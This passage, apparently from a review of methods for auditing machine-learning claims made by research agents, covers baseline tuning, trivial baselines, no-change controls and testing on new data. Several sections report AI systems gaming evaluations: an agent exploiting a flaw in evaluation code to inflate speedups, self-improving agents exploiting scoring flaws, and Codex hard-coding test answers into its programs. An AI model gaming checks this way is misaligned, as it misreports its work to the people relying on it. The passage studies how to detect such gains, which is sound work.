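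They measured speedup by comparing how much training text AdamW would need to reach the same loss as a rival optimizer. If AdamW needs 14 billion words and the rival needs 10 billion, the speedup is 1.4. No rival's speedup exceeded about 1.4, and the leading ones fell from that level on the smallest models to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At the largest size, with the most training text, models trained with AdamW averaged 67.15% on ten language benchmarks, against 66.98% for Muon, one of the strongest rivals.

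Even the 1.1-fold figure may overstate the saving in compute. Muon and similar optimizers do more computing at each step, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that kept the extra below 10%. An overhead close to 10% would cancel most of a 1.1-fold saving in training text. Their fitted curves also predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but that prediction is extrapolated from 16 runs on much smaller models.

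An audit on a small model could therefore certify a speedup that is real at that size but mostly disappears at the larger sizes people care about. Some claimed speedups do stay about the same under a fair comparison. The team behind the Soap optimizer had tuned AdamW separately and reported a speedup of 1.4, close to what Wen and colleagues measured on small models.

Equal tuning can also fail if both methods run on faulty code. The paper on Sophia, another rival to AdamW, tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but its software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, Sophia had no significant speedup on models below 0.5 billion parameters. An auditor who retuned both optimizers in the original software could easily have confirmed the claimed speedup.

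Researchers still misuse old baseline scores in 2026. The Well is a collection of physics simulations for training models to predict how fluids, stars and other systems change over time. Its creators published example scores from models with little or no tuning and a 12-hour limit on each training run, and they disclosed these limits. Other researchers then treated the scores as measures of what the architectures could do.

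In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) retuned one of these architectures, TFNO, with the same 12-hour limit. They tried only tens of settings per dataset and gave the model less information about the past than the original models received. The retuned model still had a lower error than both published models of its type on 15 of 17 tasks. On a task involving layers of fluid that slide past each other, its error was 17 times lower. A new architecture with a tenth of TFNO's published error on that task would look like a breakthrough, but it would still have a higher error than a tuned TFNO.

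Pincha and colleagues trained each chosen setting only once, so the small differences on several tasks mean little. They did not tune the other architectures, and they warn against treating their scores as the new standard.

### Choosing the baselines

An auditor also has to decide which baselines to rerun, because an agent can make a weak method look strong by comparing it with a weaker baseline. The 10.6-fold speedup in *AutoTuneBench*, for example, shrank to 2.03-fold when measured against the version the search had improved on. A sensible rule is to compare the result with the best version that existed before the claimed idea. For claims about speed, the auditor should also time both versions on its own machine, since one configuration in the study was 17% faster than the default on one computer and only 0.5% faster on another of the same model.

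*AutoTuneBench* also reports a corrected claim about the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent from the company Sakana AI that writes fast code for graphics processors. Removing results that exploited a flaw in the evaluation code lowered the agent's overall speedup from 3.13-fold to 1.49-fold. *AutoTuneBench* treats this as another case of a weak baseline, but rerunning the baseline with the same flawed code would have left the false gain in place. The auditor therefore needs its own evaluator.

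Published results can help find strong baselines. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* uses language models to extract scores from papers, and by October 2026 it held 27,723 results on 111 datasets. A program can look up a baseline there and check whether anyone has published a better score for it. In 38.5% of the cases examined, the better published score closed at least half the gap between the baseline and the leading method.

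If a published score for the baseline is higher than the agent's, the auditor should treat the gap as a warning that the agent's baseline may be under-tuned, and rerun it. The gap may also arise because the pipeline that collected the published scores merged results from incompatible experiments, which even people find hard to detect. The highest of many published scores is also partly luck, just as the best of 24 trials is higher than a typical one.

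A leaderboard covers only the methods that people in a subfield already compare. Two of the best performers in Musgrave and colleagues' study, CosFace and ArcFace, came from face recognition. Metric-learning researchers had consistently left such losses out of their comparisons, although nothing about them is specific to faces. A new area may have no leaderboard. Miyai and colleagues had people choose the starting papers and prepare the code for their agent. They said it was too early to fully automate this step, because agents in 2025 still often failed to reproduce published work.

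A well-chosen baseline needs to match the agent's version in more than running time. In *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the training algorithm in a research project's code. The benchmark then runs the agent's version from scratch for up to 12 hours. The original version gets the same hardware, time limit, evaluator and data, so any systematic difference in score must come from the agent's changes.

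However, the agent's changes may not include a better algorithm. The agent can spend its four hours on tuning, while the original code keeps its original settings. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 didn't change how the model learns, only things such as hyperparameters, training length or model capacity. Chi and colleagues ask whether the agent's code produces a better model than the old code, and the rule is fair for that question. Showing that the agent has found a better method would also require tuning the original code for four hours.

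### A procedure that software could follow

These studies suggest a procedure that a program could largely carry out by itself:

1. Record the claim as five entries: method A, baseline B, dataset D, the metric and the cost.
2. List the baselines. Include B, a copy of A with its new component switched off, the best earlier method on D that a leaderboard or literature search can find, and the standard older method in the field. If no leaderboard covers D, ask a person to approve the list.
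3. Write the common protocol and the smallest difference that will count as a gain into a file, and lock the file.
4. Run A at the agent's settings and each baseline at the settings behind its best published score, all under their original conditions. If a method doesn't come close to its reported score, look for a fault in the installation. If the cause remains unclear, return "undecided".
5. Give each method a search range that contains those settings. Try them first, then draw the same number of random settings for every method, train under the common protocol, and keep all the validation scores.
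6. If the best setting for any method lies at the edge of its range, widen the range and give all methods the same number of extra trials.
7. Choose the best setting for each method on the validation data. Train it several times from new random starts, and only then measure it on the test data.
8. Report the difference with its uncertainty, along with the expected best of n for each method, computed from the random trials alone.

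Running the copy of A with its new component switched off would show that the spam filter wins because of cleaner training data, since the copy would have the cleaner data too. *AutoTuneBench* shows that software can enforce the locked file in the third step. Its database rejects any result that breaks the protocol, such as one from a single random seed when the protocol requires two. If someone finds a flaw in the protocol after the lock, the system records the flaw but doesn't change the rules partway through.

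The second step requires most of the judgement. A program can list candidates, but deciding whether two published results are comparable, or whether a neighbouring subfield has a stronger method, takes knowledge of the field.

### Whether any budget is fair to every method

A fixed tuning budget suits some methods better than others, so which method is better can depend on the budget. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings for each of two text classifiers, a simple logistic regression and a neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, and the neural network did with more.

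Time limits have a similar effect. Pincha and colleagues repeated one of their searches with 36 hours per run instead of 12. The search chose a larger model with a lower learning rate, and the error fell by a further factor of 4.7. The 12-hour limit had favoured models that learn quickly over those that end up more accurate.

Settings that the protocol holds constant can also favour one method. Musgrave and colleagues used batches of 32 images, and a loss called FastAP did poorly. When they repeated the bird experiments with batches of 256, FastAP performed about as well as the others. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, Muon was the best optimizer when models were trained on up to four times the standard amount of text for their size, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times.

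A full claim states a budget, and an auditor can test the claim at that budget, though no audit can show that A is better than B at every budget. Pincha and colleagues recommend including the limit in the result, for example by reporting the error after at most 12 hours under a named search procedure. The auditor can also use the saved validation scores to compute each method's expected best score among n trials, for every n up to the full budget, without any new training. If A leads at every n, the verdict does not depend on the number of trials. If the two curves cross, the auditor should report where.

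Those curves don't show the effect of settings, such as batch size, that stayed the same in every trial. The auditor can change such a setting to one other value and repeat the comparison, as Musgrave and colleagues did, but it can't do this for every setting.

### Whether the auditor can tune a new method

Researchers have had years to learn how to tune the baseline, but perhaps only the agent that invented the new method has ever run it. An inexperienced auditor could easily tune the new method badly and reject a real gain. Wen and colleagues found that small departures from the best learning rate often reversed the ranking of two optimizers.

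Competent auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same claim, as experienced researchers did when comparing the optimizers Muon and Mars. Semenov and colleagues found that Mars outperformed Muon, while Wen and colleagues, working at about the same time, found the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size, because Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with much smaller batches, which suit methods like Mars that smooth out noise. In the larger experiments, Semenov and colleagues also used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models, while Wen and colleagues' searches generally favoured 0.004 to 0.008. This is one side's account, and Wen and colleagues call the batch-size explanation an initial finding.

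The fourth and fifth steps reduce this risk. If the auditor first reproduces A's reported score under the agent's conditions, a broken installation is unlikely to explain a later drop. Because the search also tries the agent's settings, it can't select any that do worse on the validation data. The agent could also submit a search range for A before the audit, since it knows which settings matter.

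Under-tuning is still harder to detect for A than for B. If the auditor under-tunes B, a better published score may reveal the mistake. A has only the agent's own score, which may be too high because the agent selected it on test data. If the auditor gets a lower score for A, it can't tell from that alone whether it tuned A badly or the agent's reported gain was illusory. It can check whether A's expected best score is still rising at the end of the budget. If it is, and A is behind or level with B, the auditor should run more trials for both methods or return "undecided".

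## Adding trivial baselines

Equal tuning can show that A beats B, but not that either is any good. Suppose 83 of the 100 test emails are ordinary mail. A program that labels every email "not spam" gets 83% right, one point more than A and three more than B, so by this metric both filters are worse than no filter. Such a program is called a trivial baseline, and the second step of a reality check is to run trivial baselines alongside A and B.

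A trivial baseline is a simple method that the auditor runs as well as possible, and it may score high. A weak baseline scores lower than it could, usually because nobody tuned it, so beating it means little. The same method can be either. A 2018 paper on CMN, a neural network that recommends items to users, reported that CMN beat a nearest-neighbour method that was run without one of its standard settings. With that setting restored and tuned, the nearest-neighbour method beat CMN on seven of eight measurements across two datasets.

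An ablation also differs from a trivial baseline. The ablation reruns A with one part switched off to see whether that part contributes. It compares A only with versions of itself, so every part can prove useful even if A loses to a far simpler method.

### The kinds

| Trivial baseline | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or last value | Gives every input the same answer, or repeats the latest observation | Recommend the most popular films to everyone |
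| Linear model | Adds up the inputs with fixed weights | Forecast electricity use as a weighted sum of past hours |
| Nearest neighbour | Copies from the most similar known cases | Recommend films similar to those a user has chosen |
| Input-blind model | Works without information the task supposedly needs | Answer questions about documents without the documents |
| Random search | Draws candidates independently and keeps the best | Ask a language model for 50 programs and keep the best one |
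| Repeated sampling | Asks the same model several times and takes the most common answer | Let a model vote on a mathematics problem |
| Random reward | Trains a model with rewards unrelated to whether it was right | Reward answers by coin flip |
| No change | Measures the original model again | Retest a language model that nobody has trained further |

Constant predictions, linear models, nearest-neighbour models and input-blind models test claims about prediction. Random search and repeated sampling test claims that an elaborate procedure finds better solutions. Random rewards and the no-change control test claims that training or self-revision improved a model.

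### Recommender systems

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched the 2015 to 2018 proceedings of four conference series and found 18 papers that proposed deep-learning methods for recommending a short list of items. They asked for any missing code and data and waited 30 days for replies. They could reproduce only seven of the papers with reasonable effort.

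They scored the simple methods with each paper's own evaluation procedure, but corrected some of its faults. They mostly ran the neural methods at their published settings, and tuned each simple method with 35 trials of Bayesian optimization. The simple methods included recommending the most popular items, several nearest-neighbour methods, and short random walks between users and items.

Even a nearest-neighbour method needs tuning. Let rᵢ be a list with a 1 for each user who chose item i and a 0 for everyone else. The similarity of items i and j is

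sᵢⱼ = (rᵢ · rⱼ) / (‖rᵢ‖ ‖rⱼ‖ + h)

where the top counts the users who chose both items, and h is the setting missing from the CMN comparison. If one person chose two obscure films and nobody else chose either, their similarity is 1 when h is zero, the same as for two films that the same 100 people chose. With h at 10, the obscure pair falls to 0.09 and the popular pair only to 0.91.

Six of the seven neural methods often lost to a simple one. On data from the review site Epinions, recommending the five most popular items to everyone found the held-out item for 54% of users, compared with 42% for CMN, one of the six. The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat all the simple methods by 10% to 20%. But it only tied with SLIM, a linear method from 2011, on the ranking measure used for tuning, and beat SLIM on another measure. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues did not count SLIM among their simple baselines,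 so what counts as "trivial" is partly a matter of judgement.

A trivial baseline can also fail to expose an illusory gain. SpectralCF, another of the seven, beat every simple method by a wide margin on the training and test sets its creators had published for one film dataset. That test set was far more skewed towards popular films than a random split would be. On random splits, SpectralCF's top 20 recommendations recovered 18.4% of the films each user had chosen, while recommending the 20 most popular films recovered 18.5%. An auditor therefore has to check the data split before trusting a win over a trivial baseline.

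The result held up in a larger sample. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

### Time-series forecasting

Researchers had adapted the Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to forecast hundreds of steps ahead, and reported large gains over older methods. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) suspected that the new models did better because they predicted all the steps at once rather than because they were Transformers. The older methods predicted one step at a time and fed each prediction back in as input, so their errors accumulated.

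To test this, they built the simplest model that also predicts all future values at once. Each future value is a weighted sum of past values, so a model that takes 336 past values and predicts 96 future ones has a single 96 × 336 matrix of weights. The table below gives mean squared errors for forecasts 96 steps ahead. FEDformer was the best of the five Transformers on these datasets.

| Dataset | Last value | Linear model | FEDformer |
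|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.588 | 0.140 | 0.193 |
| Traffic | 2.723 | 0.410 | 0.587 |
| Weather | 0.259 | 0.176 | 0.217 |
| Exchange rates | 0.081 | 0.082 | 0.148 |

Repeating the last value forecasts electricity very poorly, since electricity follows daily cycles, but it beats every Transformer on exchange rates. An auditor who ran only one trivial baseline could easily have picked the wrong one.

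The comparison was not quite equal, because the linear model was given 336 past values and the Transformers usually 96. Zeng and colleagues found that most of the Transformers did not improve with a longer history. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) then introduced one that did, PatchTST. It groups neighbouring time steps into patches and, like the linear models, handles each series separately. When every method was given 336 past values, PatchTST's error on the traffic data was 0.367, compared with 0.410 for a variant of the linear model and 0.597 for FEDformer. The linear baseline had refuted the claims for particular Transformers, but it had not ruled out a better one.

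Later work has mostly narrowed the disagreement to particular kinds of data. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) found that linear models learn regular cycles well, which are common in the benchmarks, but struggle with signals that have no cycle or with several series whose cycles differ. *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (2025) explains theoretically what Transformers cannot represent as well as classical linear forecasters. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) found that small models trained from scratch can match newer forecasters pretrained on huge collections of series, especially when data are scarce or the behaviour of the series shifts over time.

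### Gene activity and random rewards

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with trivial baselines on predicting how a cell's gene activity changes when researchers alter one or two genes. One baseline predicted no change, and another added up the separate effects of altering each gene. None of the seven models outperformed these baselines, despite being much larger. The additive baseline cannot represent interactions between genes, so the models did not show that they could predict interactions usefully.

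In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on a mathematics benchmark rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, so only about 8 points of the gain depended on the rewards being right. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families. An auditor therefore has to run the random-reward baseline on the same model that the claim is about.

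### Simple search against evolved programs

Claims about research agents are often about search, for example that one pipeline finds better programs than another. In code evolution, a language model rewrites existing programs, software scores the results, and the pipeline chooses which programs to develop further. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared such pipelines with two simple procedures. Random sampling uses the model to generate many programs independently and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran, and generates another batch.

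On nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each, random sampling matched or beat the ShinkaEvolve pipeline on four, and sequential sampling did so on six. Both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimization problems, with each method allowed 50 programs. In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat the specialized pipeline AIDE on six, but random sampling did so on only two.

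The fourth test was to design a scaffold that helps a small language model answer competition mathematics questions. The pipelines and random sampling each chose the scaffold that scored best on a small validation set. All the chosen scaffolds scored over 10% lower on the test questions, while a simple majority vote dropped by only about 5%. After ten retests of each scaffold, those from ShinkaEvolve and random sampling were indistinguishable, and both were worse than majority voting. When random sampling retested its most promising candidates before choosing, it found one about as good as a ten-answer vote.

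The trivial baseline has to be given the same information as the agent's pipeline. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for packing circles into a square includes the best known result and hints about the arrangement. All three runs with this prompt reached the bound in ShinkaEvolve's original paper, but only one of three did with a minimal prompt. If the pipeline gets the hints and random sampling doesn't, the improvement from the hints will look like the result of better search.

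Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem, so individual wins and losses may be due to luck. On one problem, the simple methods fell far short of AlphaEvolve, finding 438 points to its 593, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. A tie with random sampling is evidence against a claim that the pipeline searches better, but the programs the pipeline found may still be new and useful.

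### When one instruction accounts for the gain

Some agents try to improve themselves by rewriting their prompts, skills or memories and keeping the versions that score higher. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) audited the largest gains from such methods on 12 benchmarks with three language models. A language model flagged instructions in the rewritten text that might explain the gain. The researchers checked these by hand, wrote one rule for each of ten benchmarks before running the test, and added each rule to the original agent.

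In the 27 cases where the gain exceeded three points, the single rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The team then fixed the scoring wherever it had found a flaw, and the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The table shows four cases, in percent.

| Benchmark and model | Original | Evolved | Original plus one rule | Original, repaired scoring | Evolved, repaired scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
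| SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.3 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 69.4 | 75.3 |
| AIME 2025, GPT-5.4 nano | 32.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 87.7 |
| LiveMathematicianBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 37.0 | 73.8 | 46.7 | 60.8 | 59.6 |
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.4 | 71.0 | 67.1 | 78.3 | 85.9 |

SpreadsheetBench's scoring program read every formula as an empty cell, so the rule was to write numbers instead of formulas. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the program accepted only a bare integer, and the rule specified how to format the answer. In both cases, the original agent could already do most of the work but got no credit for it.

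LiveMathematicianBench had a different flaw. Some of its five-option questions include an option stating that a stronger result can be proven, and this option is correct every time it appears in the published questions. It is in 46 of the 106 test questions. A program that always picks it when available, and guesses otherwise, would average about 58 correct answers, or 55%, without reading any mathematics. The three models scored 29% to 39% without the evolved text. Giving them a one-sentence rule to choose this option recovered at most about half of the gain from the evolved text, because they often did not follow the rule unless they were given the longer text.

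A higher score on SearchQA is poor evidence of better reading or retrieval. The benchmark is supposed to test whether a model can answer from search results, but an input-blind baseline that removed all the results changed the three models' scores by between −2.3 and +0.9 points under repaired scoring.

The one-rule test is limited because the researchers wrote each rule after reading the evolved text. It shows that one sentence is enough to produce the gain, but not that the rest of the text is worthless. A gain that fits in one sentence may still be real. HoVer tests fact-checking across several articles. Telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to search for the entities whose pages were still missing recovered 91% of the gain on this benchmark, and the audit found no flaw in the scoring. An auditor should treat a successful one-rule test as a reason to inspect the scoring, and reject the gain only if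 it disappears once the scoring is fixed.

### Measuring a model that has not changed

Agents that keep the highest-scoring version can report progress when there is none. *The Resolution Hypothesis* found that scores recorded on the Terminal-Bench benchmark during self-improvement rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. Re-evaluating the same versions gave changes ranging from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

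The no-change control measures how much apparent improvement comes from the evaluation itself. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran an untrained copy of the language model Qwen3-8B through the same evaluation as trained copies. When the untrained copy answered each of 200 mathematics problems twice, it appeared to have learned six problems and forgotten nine by the second attempt. Much of this came from the server processing requests in batches, which changes some answers even at settings that should always give the same one.

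Even with 128 attempts per problem, a model that hasn't changed can appear to have learned something. Researchers sometimes count a problem as newly learned if the original model fails all 128 attempts and the trained model succeeds at least once. Suppose the model's true success rate on a problem is 0.5%, and training doesn't change it. The original model fails all 128 attempts with probability 0.995¹²⁸, or about 53%. The trained model then has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in its 128 attempts, in which case the problem counts as learned. In the experiment, a second run of the untrained model solved 7 of the 25 competition problems that its first run had missed.

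All seven had exactly one correct answer, so requiring two would have removed them. This fix looked perfect in one comparison of the unchanged model with itself, but across 110 such comparisons, 5.8% of the missed problems still counted as learned. Measuring the no-change control once is therefore not enough. Xu and colleagues found that even four evaluations of the untrained model gave an unreliable estimate, while nine were adequate in their study.

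Their final test checks, for each problem, whether the trained model's success rate is significantly higher than the untrained model's, which they measure by pooling 11 evaluations, or 1,408 attempts per problem. They adjust the significance threshold for the number of problems tested. When they held out each untrained evaluation in turn and treated it as a trained model, the test found no improvements. They then applied the test to 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times. Training on a stronger model's answers improved 8 to 11 of them, depending on the run, whereas training on the model's own answers improved at most two.

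The control can also confirm a real effect. On a larger set of 1,163 problems, two forms of self-training made the model lose 88 and 106 problems it had previously solved, compared with about 8 for the unchanged model, far too many to be measurement noise. The control may require no extra evaluations, because a study that trains several copies of a model has usually tested the starting model several times already.

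### Choosing trivial baselines automatically

A program can choose most trivial baselines from the type of claim.

| Type of claim | Trivial baselines to run |
|---|---|
| A classifier is more accurate | Most common class, nearest neighbour, linear model |
| A forecaster has a lower error | Last value, value one season earlier, linear model |
| A recommender ranks items better | Most popular items, nearest neighbour, short random walk |
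| A model predicts the effect of an intervention | No effect, sum of the separate effects |
| A model answers from documents or images | Same model without them, always the same option |
| A pipeline finds better programs | Independent samples with the same model, prompt and budget |
| An agent improved its own instructions | Original agent retested, original agent plus one rule |
| Training improved a model | Untrained model retested, random reward if training used rewards |

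Some fields have built such baselines into their benchmarks. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) uses GIFT-Eval, a forecasting benchmark with 97 test cases, and reports results for a last-value forecast and a seasonal forecast alongside those for the neural networks. One metric divides a method's error by that of a naive forecast, so a score near 1 means the method improves little on the naive forecast.

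The program has to classify the claim correctly before it adds a baseline. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that forecasting events needs different baselines from forecasting numbers, because the answer is usually a probability. For a one-off election, the frequency of similar past outcomes might be a sensible baseline, but repeating the last value would not be.

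New kinds of claim have no ready list of trivial baselines, but an auditor can identify what supposedly produces the gain and build a version without it. If an agent is said to design better experiments because it remembers earlier ones, the auditor can test it with an empty memory and with a memory from an unrelated project. An input-blind version of a research agent would try to reach its conclusion without running any experiments. A language model could propose such baselines, as Ellington's did for published scientific tasks, but in a new field a person should approve the list.

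The auditor should add the trivial baselines to the locked protocol file, give them the same tuning budget as A, and pick the strongest on validation data. Picking it on the test data would favour a lucky baseline and could make the auditor reject a real gain. The one-rule test needs an exception because someone has to read the agent's instructions before writing the rule, but the rule can still go into the file before anyone runs it.

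### A method that ties on the benchmark but is better elsewhere

A forecaster could plausibly tie the linear model on electricity and traffic data but do better on series whose cycles change length, because linear models struggle with irregular cycles. An auditor that treated every tie as proof of a worthless method would discard this forecaster. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) criticises long-term forecasting research for relying on fixed datasets, fixed horizons and average errors, which may miss what makes a forecast useful.

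The auditor should first ask whether the benchmark could have revealed a difference. The traffic data could, since PatchTST's error there was about 10% lower than the linear model's given the same history, so a tie on that data counts against A. On DocVQA, which tests reading of scanned documents, one original agent already scored 94% after the scoring was fixed, so even a much better agent could have scored at most 6 points higher. The result can also depend on the metric, since Mult-VAE tied with SLIM on one measure but not on another.

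If the benchmark could have shown a difference, the auditor should reject the claim that A's complexity brings a gain on that data. The agent can then submit a second claim that names the other data, and the linear model has to run there too. The agent must name the data in advance because, even if A is no better than the linear model anywhere, testing it on 20 independent datasets at the usual 5% threshold gives it a 64% chance of appearing significantly better on at least one.

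Simulation can supply the other data, but it can also favour one of the methods being compared. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares TimesFM-3, a large pre-trained forecaster from Google, with classical methods on newly generated series that the model cannot have seen in training. Some of those series come from the same families of equations that the classical methods search, which gave those methods an advantage there. A fair simulation for A would vary cycle length without using either method's equations. If A wins, the auditor can certify a gain on series with changing cycles, but its verdict on the electricity and traffic data stays the same.

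## Testing on more data

A may beat B and every trivial baseline on dataset D but still lose on other data. Dataset widening, the third step of a reality check, takes four forms.

| Form | What the auditor does | What it suggests if A's lead disappears |
|---|---|---|
| New splits | Divides the same data differently and retrains both methods | The gain depended on which examples landed in the training and test data |
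| Fresh test set | Collects new examples the way D's creators did and runs the finished models on them | The agent fitted A to the old test data, or the new examples differ in a way that hurts A more than B |
| Further datasets | Retunes and retrains both methods on other datasets for the same task | The gain may be real, but only on data like D |
| Changed conditions | Puts the finished method to its intended use | The score on D was a poor stand-in for usefulness |

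For the spam filters, the auditor could reshuffle the emails in D, collect new emails from the same mailboxes, train on another company's mail, or run both filters on a live mail server. If both filters score lower but A stays two points ahead, the claim that A beats B still holds.

### New splits of the same data

Graph neural networks classify items using the links between them, for example by guessing a paper's subject from its words and citations. By 2018, researchers had tested several new designs on the same three datasets, splitting each one the same way. In *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) reran four designs under a common training procedure, on the usual splits and on another split of the same size. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three of them on two of the datasets.

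| Network | CORA, usual split | CORA, other split | PubMed, usual split | PubMed, other split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 69.5 |
| GAT | 82.8 | 77.9 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
| MoNet | 82.2 | 77.9 | 77.7 | 70.7 |

GAT leads on CORA with the usual split, but GCN, an older and simpler network, leads with the other split. Retraining each network from new random starts would not have revealed that the ranking depends on the split, because every run would have used the same one.

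Shchur and colleagues therefore used 100 random splits of each of eight datasets, with 20 random starts per split. On CORA, GAT then averaged 81.8% and GCN 81.5%, a gap much smaller than the typical variation between runs. Across all eight datasets, GCN did best on average. Rare failed runs on a dataset of products from Amazon's photo category lowered GAT's average, with 138 of its 2,000 runs there scoring below 40%. The comparison may also be slightly unfair, because the researchers chose each network's settings on CORA and one other dataset and reused them on the other six.

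Some claims still hold on new data splits. *Variational Inference for Graph Convolutional Networks in the Absence of Graph Data* (2019) repeated its experiments on random splits after this criticism. All the methods lost a little accuracy, but the paper's method was still the most accurate on graphs with many false links.

New splits can miss problems because they reuse examples that the agent may have studied while developing its method. If an agent writes the answers for particular emails into its code, the code will get those emails right no matter how the auditor splits the data.

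### A fresh test set from the same source

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a collection of small images), which researchers had been using for almost ten years. They drew new photographs from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

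If E is a model's error rate, three gaps add up to the change in error between the old and new test sets:

- **Adaptivity gap:** E(old test) − E(old source). Researchers have fitted their models to the particular images in the old test set.
- **Distribution gap:** E(old source) − E(new source). The new procedure yields slightly different images, despite the attempt to copy the old one.
- **Generalization gap:** E(new source) − E(new test). The new test set is a random sample and may be unusually hard or easy.

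Chance could explain a change of only about one point in accuracy on a test set of 10,000 images. Telling the other two gaps apart takes scores from many models. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test set, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, but they gained more. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was about 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a two-point lead on the old test became a lead of about 2.2 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues also recovered nearly the original scores by keeping only the easiest new images, which suggests that scores fell because the new test sets were harder.

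The models ranked in almost the same order on the new test, although very small leads disappeared. The top model on the old ImageNet test scored 82.9% and the fourth scored 82.5%, but both scored 72.2% on the new test.

These results are reassuring about a decade of human research, but less so about agents, which can try far more variants against one test set and may be able to read the answers.

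### An agent that memorised its test data

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, gave two agents a task from their app for people memorising the Quran. The program had to identify, from an error-prone speech transcript, which verses someone had recited, and divide the transcript by verse. The score was the sum of three error rates, so lower was better, and an empty program scored 2.0. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each made three attempts, each limited to an hour or 30 experiments.

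In the first study, the agents were scored on the same 258 recordings they were working with, and each failure report printed the correct verses. Claude Code's programs averaged 0.078 and Codex's averaged 0.007, about ten times better. But Codex's programs contained 19 to 41 verse numbers typed directly into the code, while Claude Code's contained none. One of Codex's rules recognised a specific garbled transcript and returned its answer. The instructions did not prohibit memorising.

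For the second study, the researchers held back 107 recordings for a final test and told both agents they had done so. They also removed the correct answers from the failure reports and isolated the attempts from each other. Neither agent typed in any verse numbers this time. Two of Codex's programs still had errors of about 0.008 on the recordings they were developed on, but 0.079 and 0.087 on the held-out ones, so the development recordings revealed only about a tenth of the error.

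Codex was nevertheless slightly better at the main task, detecting and splitting verses, with an average held-out error of 0.085 compared with 0.121 for Claude Code. The researchers had correctly predicted that Codex's programs would have the larger gap between development and test scores, but this extra fitting did no visible harm to the underlying method. An auditor who rejected the whole program because it contained memorised answers could have discarded a good algorithm.

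The researchers made all the changes together, so the study can't show which one stopped the memorising. The held-out set also had too few rare cases. Only two of its recordings weren't recitation, and one Codex program misclassified one of them. That mistake added 0.5 to the program's score (lower is better) and made Codex's average total worse than Claude Code's.

### Further datasets for the same task

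A method that performs best on fresh data from one source may still do worse than others on data from elsewhere. In *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023) compared 19 algorithms on 176 datasets in table form, such as medical or financial records. They tried up to 30 settings for each algorithm on each dataset. Their main ranking covers the 98 datasets on which nearly all the algorithms ran without memory or time problems.

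Eighteen of the 19 algorithms ranked first on at least one dataset, including a nearest-neighbour method with an average rank of 13.7. Every algorithm also ranked 17th or lower on at least one dataset, and the best overall, CatBoost, had an average rank of only 5.5. For roughly a third of the datasets, lightly tuning one good algorithm mattered more than choosing between neural networks and boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees.

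A researcher who reports results on only a few datasets can make many methods look best. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, tested 13 forecasting methods on a varied collection of datasets and looked for the selection on which each method ranked highest. With four datasets, a typical number in published papers, a researcher could present 46% of the methods as the best and 77% as one of the top three. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of identifying the wrong method as best by about 40%.

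Even a fixed benchmark suite can favor some models over others, because someone chose its tasks. SuperGLUE combines eight language tasks into one score. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) re-ranked about 55 models on every possible subset of those tasks. The 70 four-task subsets produced six different winners and almost 60 different top threes.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows the extreme case with a deliberately useless idea, which is to delete the first quarter of every series before comparing them. It reports twenty datasets on which this beats the standard method, but the idea fails on the archive as a whole.

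### What a number of wins proves

Suppose A is no better than B, so that each has an even chance of winning on any dataset, and an agent tests them on ten independent datasets. The probability that A wins at least three is

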